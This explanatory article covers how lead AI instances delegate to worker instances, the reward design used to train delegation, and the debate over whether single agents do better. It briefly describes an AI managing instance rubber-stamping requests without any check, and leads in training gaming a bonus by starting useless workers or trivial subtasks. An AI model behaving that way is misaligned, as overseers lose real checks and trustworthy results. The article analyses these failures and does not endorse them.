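# Delegation and oversight between lead and worker instances in deployed AI agent systems

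## How a lead instance hands work to worker instances

In many AI products that answer research questions or write software, one running copy of a language model now splits the job into parts, gives the parts to other copies and combines what they send back. Each running copy, with its own instructions and its own working text, is an *instance*. The instance that splits the job and combines the results is the *lead* (many papers say *orchestrator*), and an instance that carries out one of the parts is a *worker* (also *subagent* or *executor*). Some systems also give one instance authority over another's decisions, roughly as a manager has over an employee. Developers and researchers disagree about whether the benefits of any of this outweigh the drawbacks, and much of the disagreement is about which text reaches which instance.

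### Agents and context windows

A language model by itself only continues text, one token at a time. A token is roughly a word or part of one, and providers count and bill model use in tokens. The model becomes an agent when software lets it act. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, defines agents as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop". In this loop, the model writes a request for a tool, such as a web search, and the surrounding software runs the search and adds the results to the text. The model then continues the longer text with another request or, once it has enough information, an answer. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, cautions that saying an agent "plans" means only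 that it produces text that would count as planning if a person had written it.

A model's context window has to hold everything the model can take into account at a given moment, including the instructions, the user's request, and every tool request and result so far. The window has a hard limit (200,000 tokens in Anthropic's 2025 research tool), but problems begin well before the window is full. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", the tendency of models to recall information less accurately as the text in the window grows. One reason is that the model relates every token to every other, so doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs. Another is that training data contain more short texts than long ones. The decline is gradual and smaller in some models than in others, but Anthropic reports it in all of them.

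The main reason to create a worker is to keep context windows small. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a request for the release years of five books. Suppose each book brings in 4,000 tokens of search results and web pages (an invented figure). A single agent that looks up the books in turn reaches the fifth with 16,000 tokens about the other four in its window, none of them useful for the fifth. If each book goes to its own worker, no worker's window holds more than 4,000 tokens of search material, and the lead's window holds five short answers. The number of token pairs drops from about 400 million (20,000²) to about 80 million (5 × 4,000²).

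The total search material is still 20,000 tokens, plus the instructions each worker needs before it can begin. Workers can also run at the same time, and each can have its own tools. But the saving in window space depends on the parts being independent, which is true of five books but usually not of five steps in one argument.

### One request from start to finish

The lead starts with the user's message and any earlier conversation. It writes a plan with five independent lookups, one for each book. It also decides how many workers to start, and could give all five titles to one worker. In some systems it could answer from memory for *The Hobbit* and send out only *Katabasis*, which came out in 2025 and may postdate the model's training. In the delegated set-ups that Stojanovska and colleagues tested, the lead has no web search, so any fact it does not already have must come through a worker.

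Next the lead writes a task description for each worker. Anthropic advises that each description contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. One might read: "Find the year Tolkien's novel *The Hobbit* was first published. Use a library or publisher's page. Return the year and the source in one sentence. Ignore other titles."

The worker normally receives this description without the user's own message, which matters even here because the user said "books" only once, at the top of the list. If the lead writes only "Find the release year of *The Lord of the Rings*", a worker could reasonably answer 2001, the year of the first film in Peter Jackson's trilogy. Four of the five titles have film versions, and people speak of a film's release more often than a novel's.

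Each worker then starts with a context window containing only its instructions and its task. It searches, opens pages and searches again. In the experiment, each worker could make two searches and open three pages. The worker assigned to *The Hobbit* gets no indication that four other workers exist or that the user wants a list. The lead cannot see the workers' searches while they are in progress. In the 2025 version of Anthropic's research tool, the lead waited for a whole batch of workers to finish and could not redirect one that had made a mistake.

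When a worker finishes, usually only its final answer enters the lead's context window, without the searches, pages and dead ends that came before it. Suppose the worker on *The Lord of the Rings* finds that the volumes came out across 1954 and 1955, and reports "1954". The lead cannot tell from this answer that the worker had to choose between two years, or even whether it opened a page or just guessed.

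A fuller report would help, and workers often write one. Anthropic says that a worker that may have used tens of thousands of tokens commonly returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. But every extra line takes up space in the context window that the lead was trying to keep clear. This tradeoff exists at any report length, though a well-chosen output format can make better use of the space.

Finally, the lead combines the five reports into one list. If a report is missing or a year looks odd, the lead can start another worker or compare the year with what the model learned in training. It cannot open the web page itself unless it has its own tools. The information from the web pages therefore reaches the user through two handoffs, from worker to lead and from lead to user.

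All six instances in this example may run on the same model, as they did in the experiment by Stojanovska and colleagues. They then share the same training, but a worker has no access to anything the lead has read since the session began. The instances may also run on different models, as when Anthropic tested its research tool with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 for the workers.

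### Temporary workers and standing colleagues

Each worker in the book example exists for one task. Reid and colleagues describe this pattern as a central orchestrator with specialised delegates that generally do not see the full task. They contrast it with persistent agents, such as HR, finance and IT agents in the same company, where each agent has a continuing job and its own memory, and control is largely decentralised.

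A *managing instance* is one that an organisation puts in charge of a lasting worker instance, with standing authority to set that worker's goals or to approve or refuse its decisions. Anthropic tried this in the shop that Claude agents run in its offices, where a "CEO" agent oversees the agent that runs the business day to day.

A lead gives out pieces of its own job and receives findings, so the main concern is whether enough information comes back. A managing instance answers requests from another agent, such as whether it may offer a customer a discount. That agent has its own history with the customer and continues working after the answer, while the managing instance may have read none of that history. Another concern with a managing instance is whether it ever refuses anything, since one that approves every request uses tokens without controlling anything.

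Some products fall between the two. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes "agent teams", in which a lead plans, assigns and supervises work, while the other members can message each other directly and share a task list. The feature is experimental and off by default, and Anthropic warns that teams use significantly more tokens than a single session.

### How Claude Code implements it

Claude Code is Anthropic's programming assistant. A developer types requests in a main conversation, and the instance in that conversation reads and edits files and runs commands. It can also act as a lead, and its workers are called subagents.

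A developer can define a type of worker in a short text file. One example in Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* has a name ("code-reviewer"), a one-line description, three tools that can only read and search files, a model (Sonnet) and two sentences of instructions. The lead uses the description to decide when to delegate. If the file doesn't specify a model, the worker by default runs on the same model as the conversation that started it.

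The software enforces the tool list, so the restriction does not depend on the worker following instructions. How much it restricts the worker depends on what the listed tools can do. According to Anthropic's documentation, a worker without any editing tool can still change files if it has Bash, a tool for running general commands.

A worker starts with its own instructions, a task message from the lead and, in most cases, the project's standing instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code. It does not receive the earlier conversation or the files the lead has read. If the developer mentioned earlier that a folder is off limits, the worker learns this only if the lead repeats it or the standing files include it.

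Anthropic's *Explore the context window* attaches illustrative numbers to one such handoff. The developer asks for research into how a program handles session timeouts:

| | Tokens |
| :- | -: |
| The lead's task message | 120 |
| The worker's other starting material | 3,670 |
| Files the worker reads | 6,100 |
| The result the lead receives | 420 |

The lead receives 420 tokens instead of 6,100 tokens of files, which saves a lot of space in its context window. But the worker has to load almost 3,800 tokens before it opens a file, so on these figures the two instances together load more text than one instance would by reading the files itself. Whether delegation is worthwhile depends on how much work the lead still has to do with the space it saved.

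By default, only a worker's final report returns to the lead, but Claude Code saves a transcript of each worker's steps, which the developer can open. The lead can also resume many finished workers with their full history and ask a follow-up question. One kind of worker, the *fork*, starts with a copy of the entire conversation, which solves most of the problem of missing background, while its steps still stay out of the lead's context window.

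By default, workers can start other workers, down to three layers below the main conversation, and each layer adds another summary between the files and the user. The software blocks the lead from starting another worker while 20 are running, but it doesn't cap the total over a session. In one permission mode, an automated classifier reviews a worker's actions and report before the lead receives the report. Anthropic tells developers to keep work in the main conversation if it needs frequent back-and-forth or if its phases share a lot of context.

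### Four failures and two views

Four things can go wrong in such systems:

- The handoff is vague: the task description leaves out something the worker needs, such as the word "book".
- Workers duplicate effort, running the same searches because nothing in their tasks keeps them apart.
- The lead overspawns, which means that it starts more workers than the job needs and pays for all of them.
- A lead or a managing instance rubber-stamps, approving what it receives without any check that could have led to a refusal. Reid and colleagues think this likely, since in their account LLM agents typically accept a peer's flawed output uncritically.

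In Anthropic's data, agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and systems with several agents use about fifteen times as many, so adding workers nearly quadruples the token use of a single agent.

Anthropic's account of its research tool is the main statement of the view that delegation is worth its drawbacks for the right jobs, because a lead can learn to delegate well. On this view, vague tasks, overlapping searches and needless workers mostly result from poor instructions to the lead, which developers can improve.

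The other view is that one agent should normally do the work itself and use the tools directly, because the handoff itself loses information. A lead can leave out a detail because nothing in its context window marks it as important, and a worker can drop a finding because it has never seen the purpose of the task. Better instructions would reduce these losses but not eliminate them.

The two sides agree on a good deal. Anthropic itself says that delegation suits work with many dependencies between agents badly, and that most coding tasks are harder to divide than research. The two sides disagree about jobs that do divide cleanly, like the five books. The fair comparison for those jobs is a *single-agent baseline*, in which one instance does the same job using the tools directly.

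## The view that a lead can be taught to delegate well

Early versions of Anthropic's research tool delegated badly. Its engineers rewrote the lead's instructions, and in June 2025 the company reported that the tool outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Anthropic's account of this work is the best reason to think that vague tasks and needless workers can be fixed. A stronger version of the view is that written instructions are a stopgap, and that developers will train models to delegate, as they already train them to use tools. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, has since trained models this way.

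### How the research tool works

The tool, called Research, lets Claude search the web, a user's Google Workspace and other connected sources. Anthropic gave it a lead and workers because it is hard to list the steps of a research job in advance: what the first search turns up changes what to look for next. Many older systems fetch the passages most similar to the question and write an answer from those. Research works in rounds:

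1. The lead thinks through the question and saves its plan to a memory outside the context window. The software cuts off anything beyond the window's limit, so a plan that existed only in the window could disappear halfway through the job.
2. The lead starts workers, usually three to five at once, each with its own part of the question.
3. Each worker searches, often with three or more tools at the same time. After each set of results it writes out some reasoning about how good they are, what is missing and what to search for next.
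4. The lead combines the findings and decides whether they are enough. If they aren't, it changes its strategy or starts more workers.
5. Once the lead has enough, the findings go to a separate citation agent. This agent goes through the documents and the report and finds the specific passages to cite.

The user then receives the report with its citations. According to Anthropic, running workers and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries, compared with early agents that ran searches one at a time.

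Step 4 gives the lead a chance to repair a bad first division of the work. If three workers report back and none has covered prices, the lead can send out a fourth, but it can only do this for gaps it can see from the reports. In step 5, the citation agent gets the finished text and the original documents, which the lead may know only through its workers' summaries. But Anthropic describes the agent's job as placing citations, and doesn't mention any power to send an unsupported claim back.

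### The early failures and the written remedies

Early versions of the lead started as many as 50 workers for simple queries. Agents searched the web endlessly for sources that did not exist and distracted each other with constant updates. The engineers rebuilt the system in a test console, with the same instructions and tools, and watched agents work step by step. They saw agents keep working when they already had enough results, write long search queries that returned very little, and pick the wrong tools.

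The most instructive failure began with a short task description, "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. None had misread the task, since the phrase fits both periods. Each worker's context window also lacked the tasks given to the others.

Anthropic's remedy was to teach the lead to include the four parts listed earlier (objective, output format, guidance on tools and sources, boundaries) in every description. Anthropic doesn't print a repaired version of the semiconductor task. The invented one below is for one worker out of three:

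> Find out which types of computer chip are in short supply in mid-2025, and why. Return at most ten items, each with the chip type, the cause, the source's date and a link. Begin with short, broad searches. Prefer company filings and industry bodies to general news summaries. Leave out the 2021 car industry shortage and government subsidies, which other workers are covering. Stop after 15 searches even if the list is incomplete.

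The first two sentences are the objective and the format, the next two are guidance on sources, and the last two are boundaries. To write the boundaries, the lead must first divide the subject into three parts that don't overlap, so much of the repair happens in the plan, before the lead writes any description. The lead also has to settle what the user meant. If the user wanted to know about 2021, a precise description of the wrong job is worse than the vague one, which sent one worker to the right year.

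Anthropic found that agents judge badly how much effort a question deserves, so the engineers also wrote scaling rules into the instructions:

| Kind of query | Workers | Tool calls |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 | 10–15 each |
| Complex research | more than 10 | no figure, but clearly divided responsibilities |

Fifty workers making only three calls each would make 150 calls on a question for which the rules allow at most ten. The lead still has to judge what kind of question it has. "Which of these two drugs is safer?" reads like a direct comparison but could easily need complex research. Anthropic says that overinvestment in simple queries was common in early versions and that the rules help prevent it. It does not report how often this happened before or after the rules were introduced, and later measurements, from 2026, show that unnecessary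 delegation still occurs.

Several other repairs also changed only text. Human testers noticed that agents preferred content farms (sites built to rank high in search results) to academic papers and personal blogs that ranked lower, so the engineers added rules about source quality. Claude could often work out the cause of a failure and suggest better wording when given the instructions and an example of the failure. In one case the engineers had an agent try a badly described tool dozens of times and rewrite its description, and later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time.

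This is decent evidence that instructions matter a great deal. Anthropic says that early in development, one change of wording might raise a success rate from 30% to 80%, which is large enough to show up in about 20 test queries. It also says that small changes to the lead can change the workers' behaviour unpredictably. A team that fixes delegation by rewriting instructions therefore has to test again after every rewrite, and can't be confident that the same text will work on the next model.

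### What the 90.2% figure supports

The team of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 described earlier had its largest advantage over a single Claude Opus 4 on broad questions with many independent parts. One test question was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split the companies among workers and found the answers, while the single agent searched through them slowly and failed.

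That example makes the gain believable. The index has about 70 such companies. If each required 4,000 tokens of search material (the invented figure from the book example), one agent would gather about 280,000 tokens, well over its limit of 200,000.

The 90.2% figure is hard to interpret because the evaluation was internal and Anthropic published neither the questions nor the two scores. If it is a relative gain, as the wording suggests, and the scale had a fixed maximum, the single agent scored at most 53% of the marks. The two scores could have been 10 and 19 out of 100, or 45 and 86. Anthropic graded research reports with a language model, which gave each report a score from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail. The model checked whether claims matched their sources and whether citations supported the claims, as well as completeness, source quality, and sensible use of tools. Anthropic found that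 one such judge agreed with people better than a panel of several did. The method is reasonable, but nobody outside the company can rerun the test.

A bigger problem is the number of tokens each side used, since adding workers nearly quadruples the token use of a single agent. In Anthropic's analysis of results on BrowseComp, a public OpenAI benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic concludes that systems with several agents work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

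If that is right, it is unclear how much delegation contributed to the result. The team probably used several times as many tokens as the single agent, which on Anthropic's own analysis would predict a better result even if the lead delegated no better than average. The account doesn't say that the single agent had an equal token budget, so the 90.2% figure doesn't establish whether one agent could have done as well with the same number of tokens.

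Anthropic does have an answer, which is that one agent can't make good use of so many tokens because its window fills up. Separate windows are a way of spending more. For the board members this seems right. But there are other ways to spend more, such as letting one agent throw away old search results and carry on, or running it several times and keeping the best answer. Anthropic reports neither comparison. (Moonshot later tried the first, with interesting results.)

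The variance figure describes how scores varied on BrowseComp, a different test from the one that produced the 90.2%, and a correlation can't establish how much another million tokens would improve scores. Anthropic mentions in the same passage that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the older model's token budget. So better models can provide some of the gain that extra tokens would, and a gain measured on 2025 models may not hold for their successors.

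Anthropic has released several generations of models since then and has kept writing about delegation. Its Claude Code documentation, described above, combines written guidance for the lead with limits that the software enforces. In 2026, Anthropic also published a guide, *Building multi-agent systems: when and how to use them*, which Moonshot cites to support the claim that agents working one step at a time run into bottlenecks on broad jobs.

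### Why the rules might give way to training

*Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) uses Anthropic's tool as its main example of something that will not last. Anson Ho and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published the piece two months after Anthropic's account.

Proponents of this view accept that the gains from parallel work are large, citing Anthropic's figures. They argue that instances working side by side will increasingly need to coordinate. The workers in the research tool only read, so they can duplicate each other's work but can't damage it. In Claude Code, several instances may edit the same project, and one can undo or break another's recent changes. The same would happen with a shared spreadsheet. Someone who writes fixed roles in advance can't foresee all of these conflicts, whereas an instance doing the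 job has the relevant information.

The argument for training is partly historical. Users of GPT-4 often added "let's think step by step" to their questions because it improved the answers, until developers trained models to reason at length without it. Ho and Denain expect training to make rules about the number of workers unnecessary too. AI companies have large amounts of computing power for trial and error, and a model that has tried dividing many jobs in many ways should eventually delegate better than one following a page of advice. They connect this with remarks by Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, about the "bitter lesson", the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to outperform hand-built knowledge.

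The historical comparison is suggestive, but I think delegation is harder to train because it is harder to tell whether the lead did it well, a problem Moonshot's engineers ran into. If one model solves a maths problem correctly, that is fairly good evidence that its reasoning was useful. But a correct answer from a lead and six workers may mean that the lead divided the job well, or that one worker made up for a poor division. Epoch AI also overstates how rigid Anthropic's rules are, since most of them are ranges and the lead chooses within them.

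Ho and Denain discuss two objections. The first is that many customers would rather pay less for a slightly worse answer than pay for a team's extra tokens. They reply that some work, above all programming, is valuable enough to justify the price. The second is that delegation helps only with jobs whose parts need little shared context. They call the share of such jobs an open problem and say they believe such jobs make up most economically relevant tasks, but they offer no measurement. Programming is a slightly awkward example for them, because Anthropic had just described it as harder to divide than research.

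They also said that major announcements of models trained to coordinate would not surprise them within a year or two. The first detailed announcement came about six months later.

### How Moonshot rewards a lead

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 can run as an "agent swarm", in which a lead directs up to 100 workers. The technical report by Moonshot's Kimi Team, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains how the team trained the lead. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey from May 2026, describes K2.5 as the only industrial system in its collection with explicit public disclosure of this kind of training.

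The method is reinforcement learning. A model attempts a job many times, each attempt receives a numerical score (the *reward*), and training adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Moonshot gave the lead tools for creating a worker and assigning it a task. Training could then make the lead more or less likely to start a worker, just as it could with running a search.

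Only the lead is trained. The workers are saved copies of the model from an earlier stage, and the team kept them fixed throughout to deal with the problem of assigning credit. The final answer can be right even if some workers did badly, or wrong even if some did well, so a reward based on it would often reinforce the wrong behavior in workers. With the workers fixed, the lead can treat their reports as outside information, like search results. The team began with small models as workers, which are cheaper to run, and later moved to larger ones.

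Training the lead can teach it which task descriptions get useful reports from these particular workers, but it gives the workers no practice in reporting what a lead needs.

The lead's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (reward for starting workers) + λ₂ × (share of assigned subtasks completed) + (quality of the final result)

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the first two parts count. Each of those parts addresses one way the training can go wrong.

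One is that the lead stops delegating altogether, which the team calls *serial collapse*. Suppose that an untrained lead succeeds on 40% of jobs when it works alone and on 30% when it delegates, because its task descriptions are still poor. A reward for results alone would teach it to work alone, and it would never get the practice that might have raised the 30% to 60%. A bonus of 0.2 for starting workers changes the comparison: delegating now earns 0.5 on average, against 0.4 for working alone. (These numbers are invented.)

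But the lead can also get the bonus by starting lots of workers with nothing useful to do, which the team calls *spurious parallelism*. The second part of the reward counters this by rewarding subtasks that workers complete, so workers with impossible or empty assignments add less to the reward. A lead could probably still exploit this by handing out trivial subtasks, since workers would complete nearly all of them.

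To guard against this, the team gradually reduces both weights to zero during training. Kimi's announcement of the model describes a reward that encourages parallel work early on and shifts gradually towards success at the task. By the end, training rewards the lead only for the quality of the final result, and no longer for starting workers or having them finish.

### Counting the slowest worker

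The team also changed how it counts effort. Instead of limiting the total number of steps in an attempt, it limits the *critical steps*. An attempt consists of stages, and in each stage the lead either uses a tool itself or starts a batch of workers that run at the same time. A batch takes as long as its slowest worker, so:

critical steps = sum over all stages of (the lead's own steps + the steps of the slowest worker in that stage)

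Suppose the job is to look up 20 companies and each lookup takes six steps. Starting a batch costs the lead one step, and the final write-up is left out:

| How the lead divides the job | Total steps | Critical steps |
| :- | -: | -: |
| It does everything itself | 120 | 120 |
| 20 workers, one after another | 140 | 140 |
| 4 workers at once, one with 17 companies and three with 1 each | 121 | 103 |
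| 4 workers at once, 5 companies each | 121 | 31 |
| 20 workers at once, 1 company each | 121 | 7 |
| 40 workers at once, two on each company | 241 | 7 |

With a limit of, say, 50 critical steps, the lead can finish the job only by dividing the work fairly evenly among workers and starting them together, which is what the team wanted it to learn. It would run out of steps if it worked alone, started workers one at a time, or gave nearly everything to one of them.

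In the last row, however, doubling the number of workers doubles the work but adds no critical steps. The survey says the measure penalises fake parallelism, but under the formula it does so only when the extra workers slow a batch down or need a batch of their own. *Kimi K2.5* says more cautiously that excessive subtasks bring "little benefit". None of the three parts of the reward counts the workers' tokens. The method therefore strongly discourages a lead from starting too few workers, but is less effective at discouraging it from starting too many.

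The team also built its training prompts around jobs that are hard to complete one step at a time, such as searches across many independent sources, analysis of long documents and large downloads. The prompts don't tell the lead to delegate, but the team says they are designed to favour it, so the lead practised mostly on jobs where delegation was the right choice. The team says it doesn't assume that parallel work is better and that the lead learns whether to use it, but it describes no training jobs that would have suited a single agent better. Accuracy and the average number of parallel workers both rose during training, which could mean that the lead was learning to divide work well or simply to divide every job.

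*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) reports on a much smaller trained lead with a similar feature. The lead has about 4 billion parameters and directs three models of 20 to 30 billion. The developers trained it first on 4,470 successful examples, chosen with a preference for runs that recovered from a tool failure, and then with reinforcement learning on 3,742 maths problems. They had a larger model try each candidate problem eight times and dropped those it always or never solved, since reinforcement learning gains almost nothing from them. This makes sense for training, but it removes the easiest problems, on which a lead could best learn to work without help. The developers instead set a fixed limit of four calls at a time over at most 12 rounds.

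*SwarmBench* (2026) offers an outside check on K2.5 as a lead. It measures the average number of workers running at once and the time this saves, calculated as the time the work would have taken in sequence divided by the time it actually took. K2.5 ran the most workers on average of the models tested, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. *SwarmBench* attributes savings to the structure of the work, such as less waiting and less repetition, rather than to the number of workers. K2.5 should have learned this from being trained on critical steps, so the training may have carried over only partly to a set-up that Moonshot didn't build.

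Moonshot seems to think that how Kimi's swarm sets the number of workers still needs improvement. When it introduced the swarm, the company listed "dynamic control of parallel width" among future improvements, along with direct communication between workers.

### What the trained lead achieved

Moonshot's tests put the swarm ahead of a single K2.5 on all three benchmarks it chose:

| Benchmark | Single K2.5 | K2.5 swarm |
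| :- | -: | -: |
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many items) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

Moonshot designed the third benchmark to reward dividing the work, with tasks such as reading more than 100 documents or writing more than 100,000 words, so a large gain on it is unsurprising.

For the first row, Moonshot also ran a comparison that is missing from Anthropic's account. It tested a single K2.5 that discards its accumulated history when the window gets too full and then carries on. This agent scored 74.9, which is 3.5 points below the swarm. Clearing the window, without any workers, therefore recovered 14.3 of the 17.8 points that separate the original single agent from the swarm, or about 80%.

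This comparison still didn't hold compute equal. In the BrowseComp test, the lead could take 15 steps and each worker 100, which allows a swarm far more total work than it probably needed. In the WideSearch test, according to the notes in Kimi's announcement, the single agent couldn't clear its context window, and any job that overflowed the window counted as a failure. Some of the 6.3-point gain may therefore come from overflows that the discarding method would have prevented.

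The case for the swarm is stronger on speed. On WideSearch it reached a given F1 score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and the advantage grew with the target score. An F1 score is high only if an agent finds most of the right items and includes few wrong ones. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's running time rose from about 1.8 to more than 7 times a reference time, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times. For a user waiting for a long list, the time saved could be worth the extra tokens even if the list is no better.

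Moonshot also argues that a swarm differs in kind from a single agent. When a single agent's context window fills, the software has to summarise or discard some of the contents, and Moonshot calls the resulting loss a "structural ceiling" on what one agent can do. A swarm keeps each part of the job in a separate window from the start. But a worker's report to the lead is also a summary and can lose information in the same way.

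None of these tests compares a trained lead with a prompted one. To find out what the training added, Moonshot would have to run K2.5 as a lead before and after the training, on the same jobs and with the same workers. The closest evidence in *Kimi K2.5* is that accuracy rose during training on the kind of jobs the lead was practising. According to the May 2026 survey, outsiders can't reproduce the full details, including experiments that remove one component at a time, so it is hard to know whether the starting bonus, the completion reward or the limit on critical steps helped most.

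Moonshot has continued with the approach. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* says that the next model, K2.6, can use up to 300 workers and 4,000 steps, and credits the same training method. Verdent, a software vendor, reports from Moonshot's model card that the swarm's BrowseComp score rose by 7.9 points, which would make it 86.3. Verdent also says that Moonshot has not disclosed what it changed in the training. Kimi's *Agent Swarm* lists the same limits for the current model, K3, and the same speed-up of 3 to 4.5 times that Moonshot first reported for K2.5.

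K3 also has a context window of a million tokens, about four times the size of the one K2.5 had in its tests. In the notes to the K3 announcement of July 2026, Kimi reports a BrowseComp score of 90.4 using the full window without clearing old material, and mentions no swarm. That is about four points above the K2.6 swarm's score, on the benchmark where the swarm had gained the most. K3 is a much larger model than K2.5, however, so the larger window can't explain all of the improvement.

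## The view that one agent should keep the work

In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) advised developers against designs like that of Anthropic's research tool, one day before Anthropic published its account of the tool. Walden Yan is a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the programming agent Devin. He mainly argues that every action includes small decisions the instance never states, so workers who can't see each other's actions will make conflicting decisions, even with better task descriptions.

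### Decisions that no worker reports

Yan's example is a request for a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player taps to steer a bird through gaps between green pipes. The lead asks one worker for the moving background and another for the bird. The first worker builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. Both workers have misunderstood the task, and the lead has to combine their results.

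Yan doesn't think sending both workers the user's original request is enough to fix a vague handoff like this one. In a real product, the request often comes out of a long conversation, and the lead may have read files before deciding how to divide the job. Details from either can change what a subtask means, so his first principle is that instances should share their full histories.

In his second version, both workers have the full history and understand the job. The bird and the background still have different visual styles, because the history doesn't specify one and neither worker can see what the other is drawing. This leads to his second principle: "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results."

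Suppose two workers are building a game in which a bird flies between pipes. The first leaves a gap of 100 pixels between the upper and lower pipes, and the second makes each tap lift the bird by 120. Each part works when its worker tests it, but the combined game is unplayable. The mismatch is hard to repair because neither worker reports its number, having seen nothing in its task to suggest that anything depended on it. A single agent that had just drawn the gap would still have its size in the context window when deciding how far each tap should lift the bird.

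Anthropic drew boundaries between the workers to stop the semiconductor searches from overlapping. Boundaries alone don't make a bird and a background fit together. For that, the lead would have to set the gap, the height of a jump, the screen size, the speed of the pipes and what counts as a collision. It would also have to know that these were the choices that mattered before any worker had written code, which means doing a good part of the design itself.

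Yan therefore recommends one agent that does everything in sequence. For jobs that overflow the context window, he suggests a second model that compresses the history into key details, events and decisions. Cognition trained a small model for this, and Yan warns that compression is hard to get right. It loses information, as a worker's report does, but the compressing model works from everything the agent has done so far, and no other instance is making decisions at the same time. In Moonshot's BrowseComp test, a single agent that just discarded old material recovered most of the swarm's gain, which suggests that even a crude form of compression can work well.

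Yan also describes a real handoff that developers removed. In 2024 many models were bad at editing code, so Devin and other products had a large model describe each change in words and a small model rewrite the file. The small model would misread instructions that were even slightly ambiguous. By 2025 a single model more often both chose the edit and made it. The post contains no error rates or other measurements, so readers have to judge it as an argument from experience.

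### What Cognition revised

Ten months later, Cognition was running multi-agent systems itself. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still holds that agents writing in parallel make conflicting choices. In his account, the arrangement that works is narrower, with one agent making all the changes and the others advising or reviewing.

Cognition's main example is a reviewer of Devin's code. It finds an average of two bugs per pull request (a proposed set of changes), about 58% of them severe, such as logic errors or security holes. The reviewer works best when it starts without any of Devin's context, which is nearly the opposite of the first principle from 2025. Yan explains that a reviewer without the instructions has to reason backwards from the code, and so may question something the user wrongly asked for. Its context is also short, while Devin's has been filling up for hours. Devin then uses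 what it knows about the user's wishes to decide which findings to act on.

Yan reports that the reviewer finds two bugs per pull request, which sounds useful, but he doesn't say how many of its findings were wrong. He also doesn't say how many of the bugs Devin would have found by rereading its own code with a cleared context window, which is the comparison a defender of the single agent would want.

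A second arrangement lets a small, cheap model do the work and consult a larger one when it gets stuck. Cognition tried this by pairing its own SWE-1.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the small model was too poor at judging when and what to ask. Passing on the whole context with a broad question ("what should I do?") worked better than passing on selected facts with a narrow one. When both models were strong, the arrangement improved results in the hardest cases.

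The largest revision lets a manager Devin divide a big job among child Devins. Cognition found that managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they barely knew and assumed their children had the same information they did. Children also didn't pass on discoveries that their siblings needed. In 2025 Yan expected communication between agents to "come for free" as agents got better at talking to people. In 2026 he reports that each of these problems took dedicated work, which isn't finished. The children presumably write code in parallel, so the single-writer rule seems to apply to each piece of the job but no longer to the whole. Yan still calls looser swarms, in which agents negotiate freely, "mostly a distraction".

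### How far Anthropic agrees

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* goes much further towards Yan's position than the company's 2025 caution about dividing up coding work did. It reports that some teams spent months on elaborate designs and then found that better instructions for one agent gave equivalent results. In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent designs typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on equivalent tasks, because instances duplicate context, exchange messages and summarise their results for each other.

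In one experiment, Anthropic gave the roles of planner, implementer, tester and reviewer to separate workers, which used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Anthropic compares this to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as it passes from person to person. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), a write-up of a session with Yan, uses the same comparison.

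Anthropic advises dividing a job by the context each part needs. An instance that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes the reasons the code was written that way. Anthropic accepts adding workers when the context window is crowded, when parts of the job can run in parallel, or when one agent has too many tools (often 20 or more) or needs conflicting instructions.

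On this view, the drawbacks of delegating probably outweigh the benefits outside these cases. Even in these cases, there may be a cheaper remedy. For example, a search tool that loads other tools only when the agent needs them can cut token use by up to 85%.

Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* also advises against using subagents for small tasks, for two workers editing the same file, and for steps that each need the full output of the one before. It warns that too many specialist workers make the lead's choice among them less reliable. The two guides conflict on how to build an ordinary new feature. This one recommends a chain of workers for design, implementation and testing, while the other advises against dividing the planning, implementation and testing of the same feature. Yan's argument favours keeping the work in one context window.

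Anthropic also expects some workers to become unnecessary. It says compressing old context already lets one agent work through much longer jobs, and strong leads such as Claude Opus 4.5 can increasingly judge a worker's output without a separate verifier. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) argues more generally that the software around a model is built on assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these become outdated as models improve. If a developer added a worker because an older model's context window filled up too fast, that worker could easily rest on an outdated assumption, as Cognition's small editing model did.

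### One agent against a team

Yan published no comparison, and Anthropic reported a 90.2% gain but did not say the systems it compared had equal budgets. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) attempts a controlled comparison. The researchers, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on up to six benchmarks. A revised version covers 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design.

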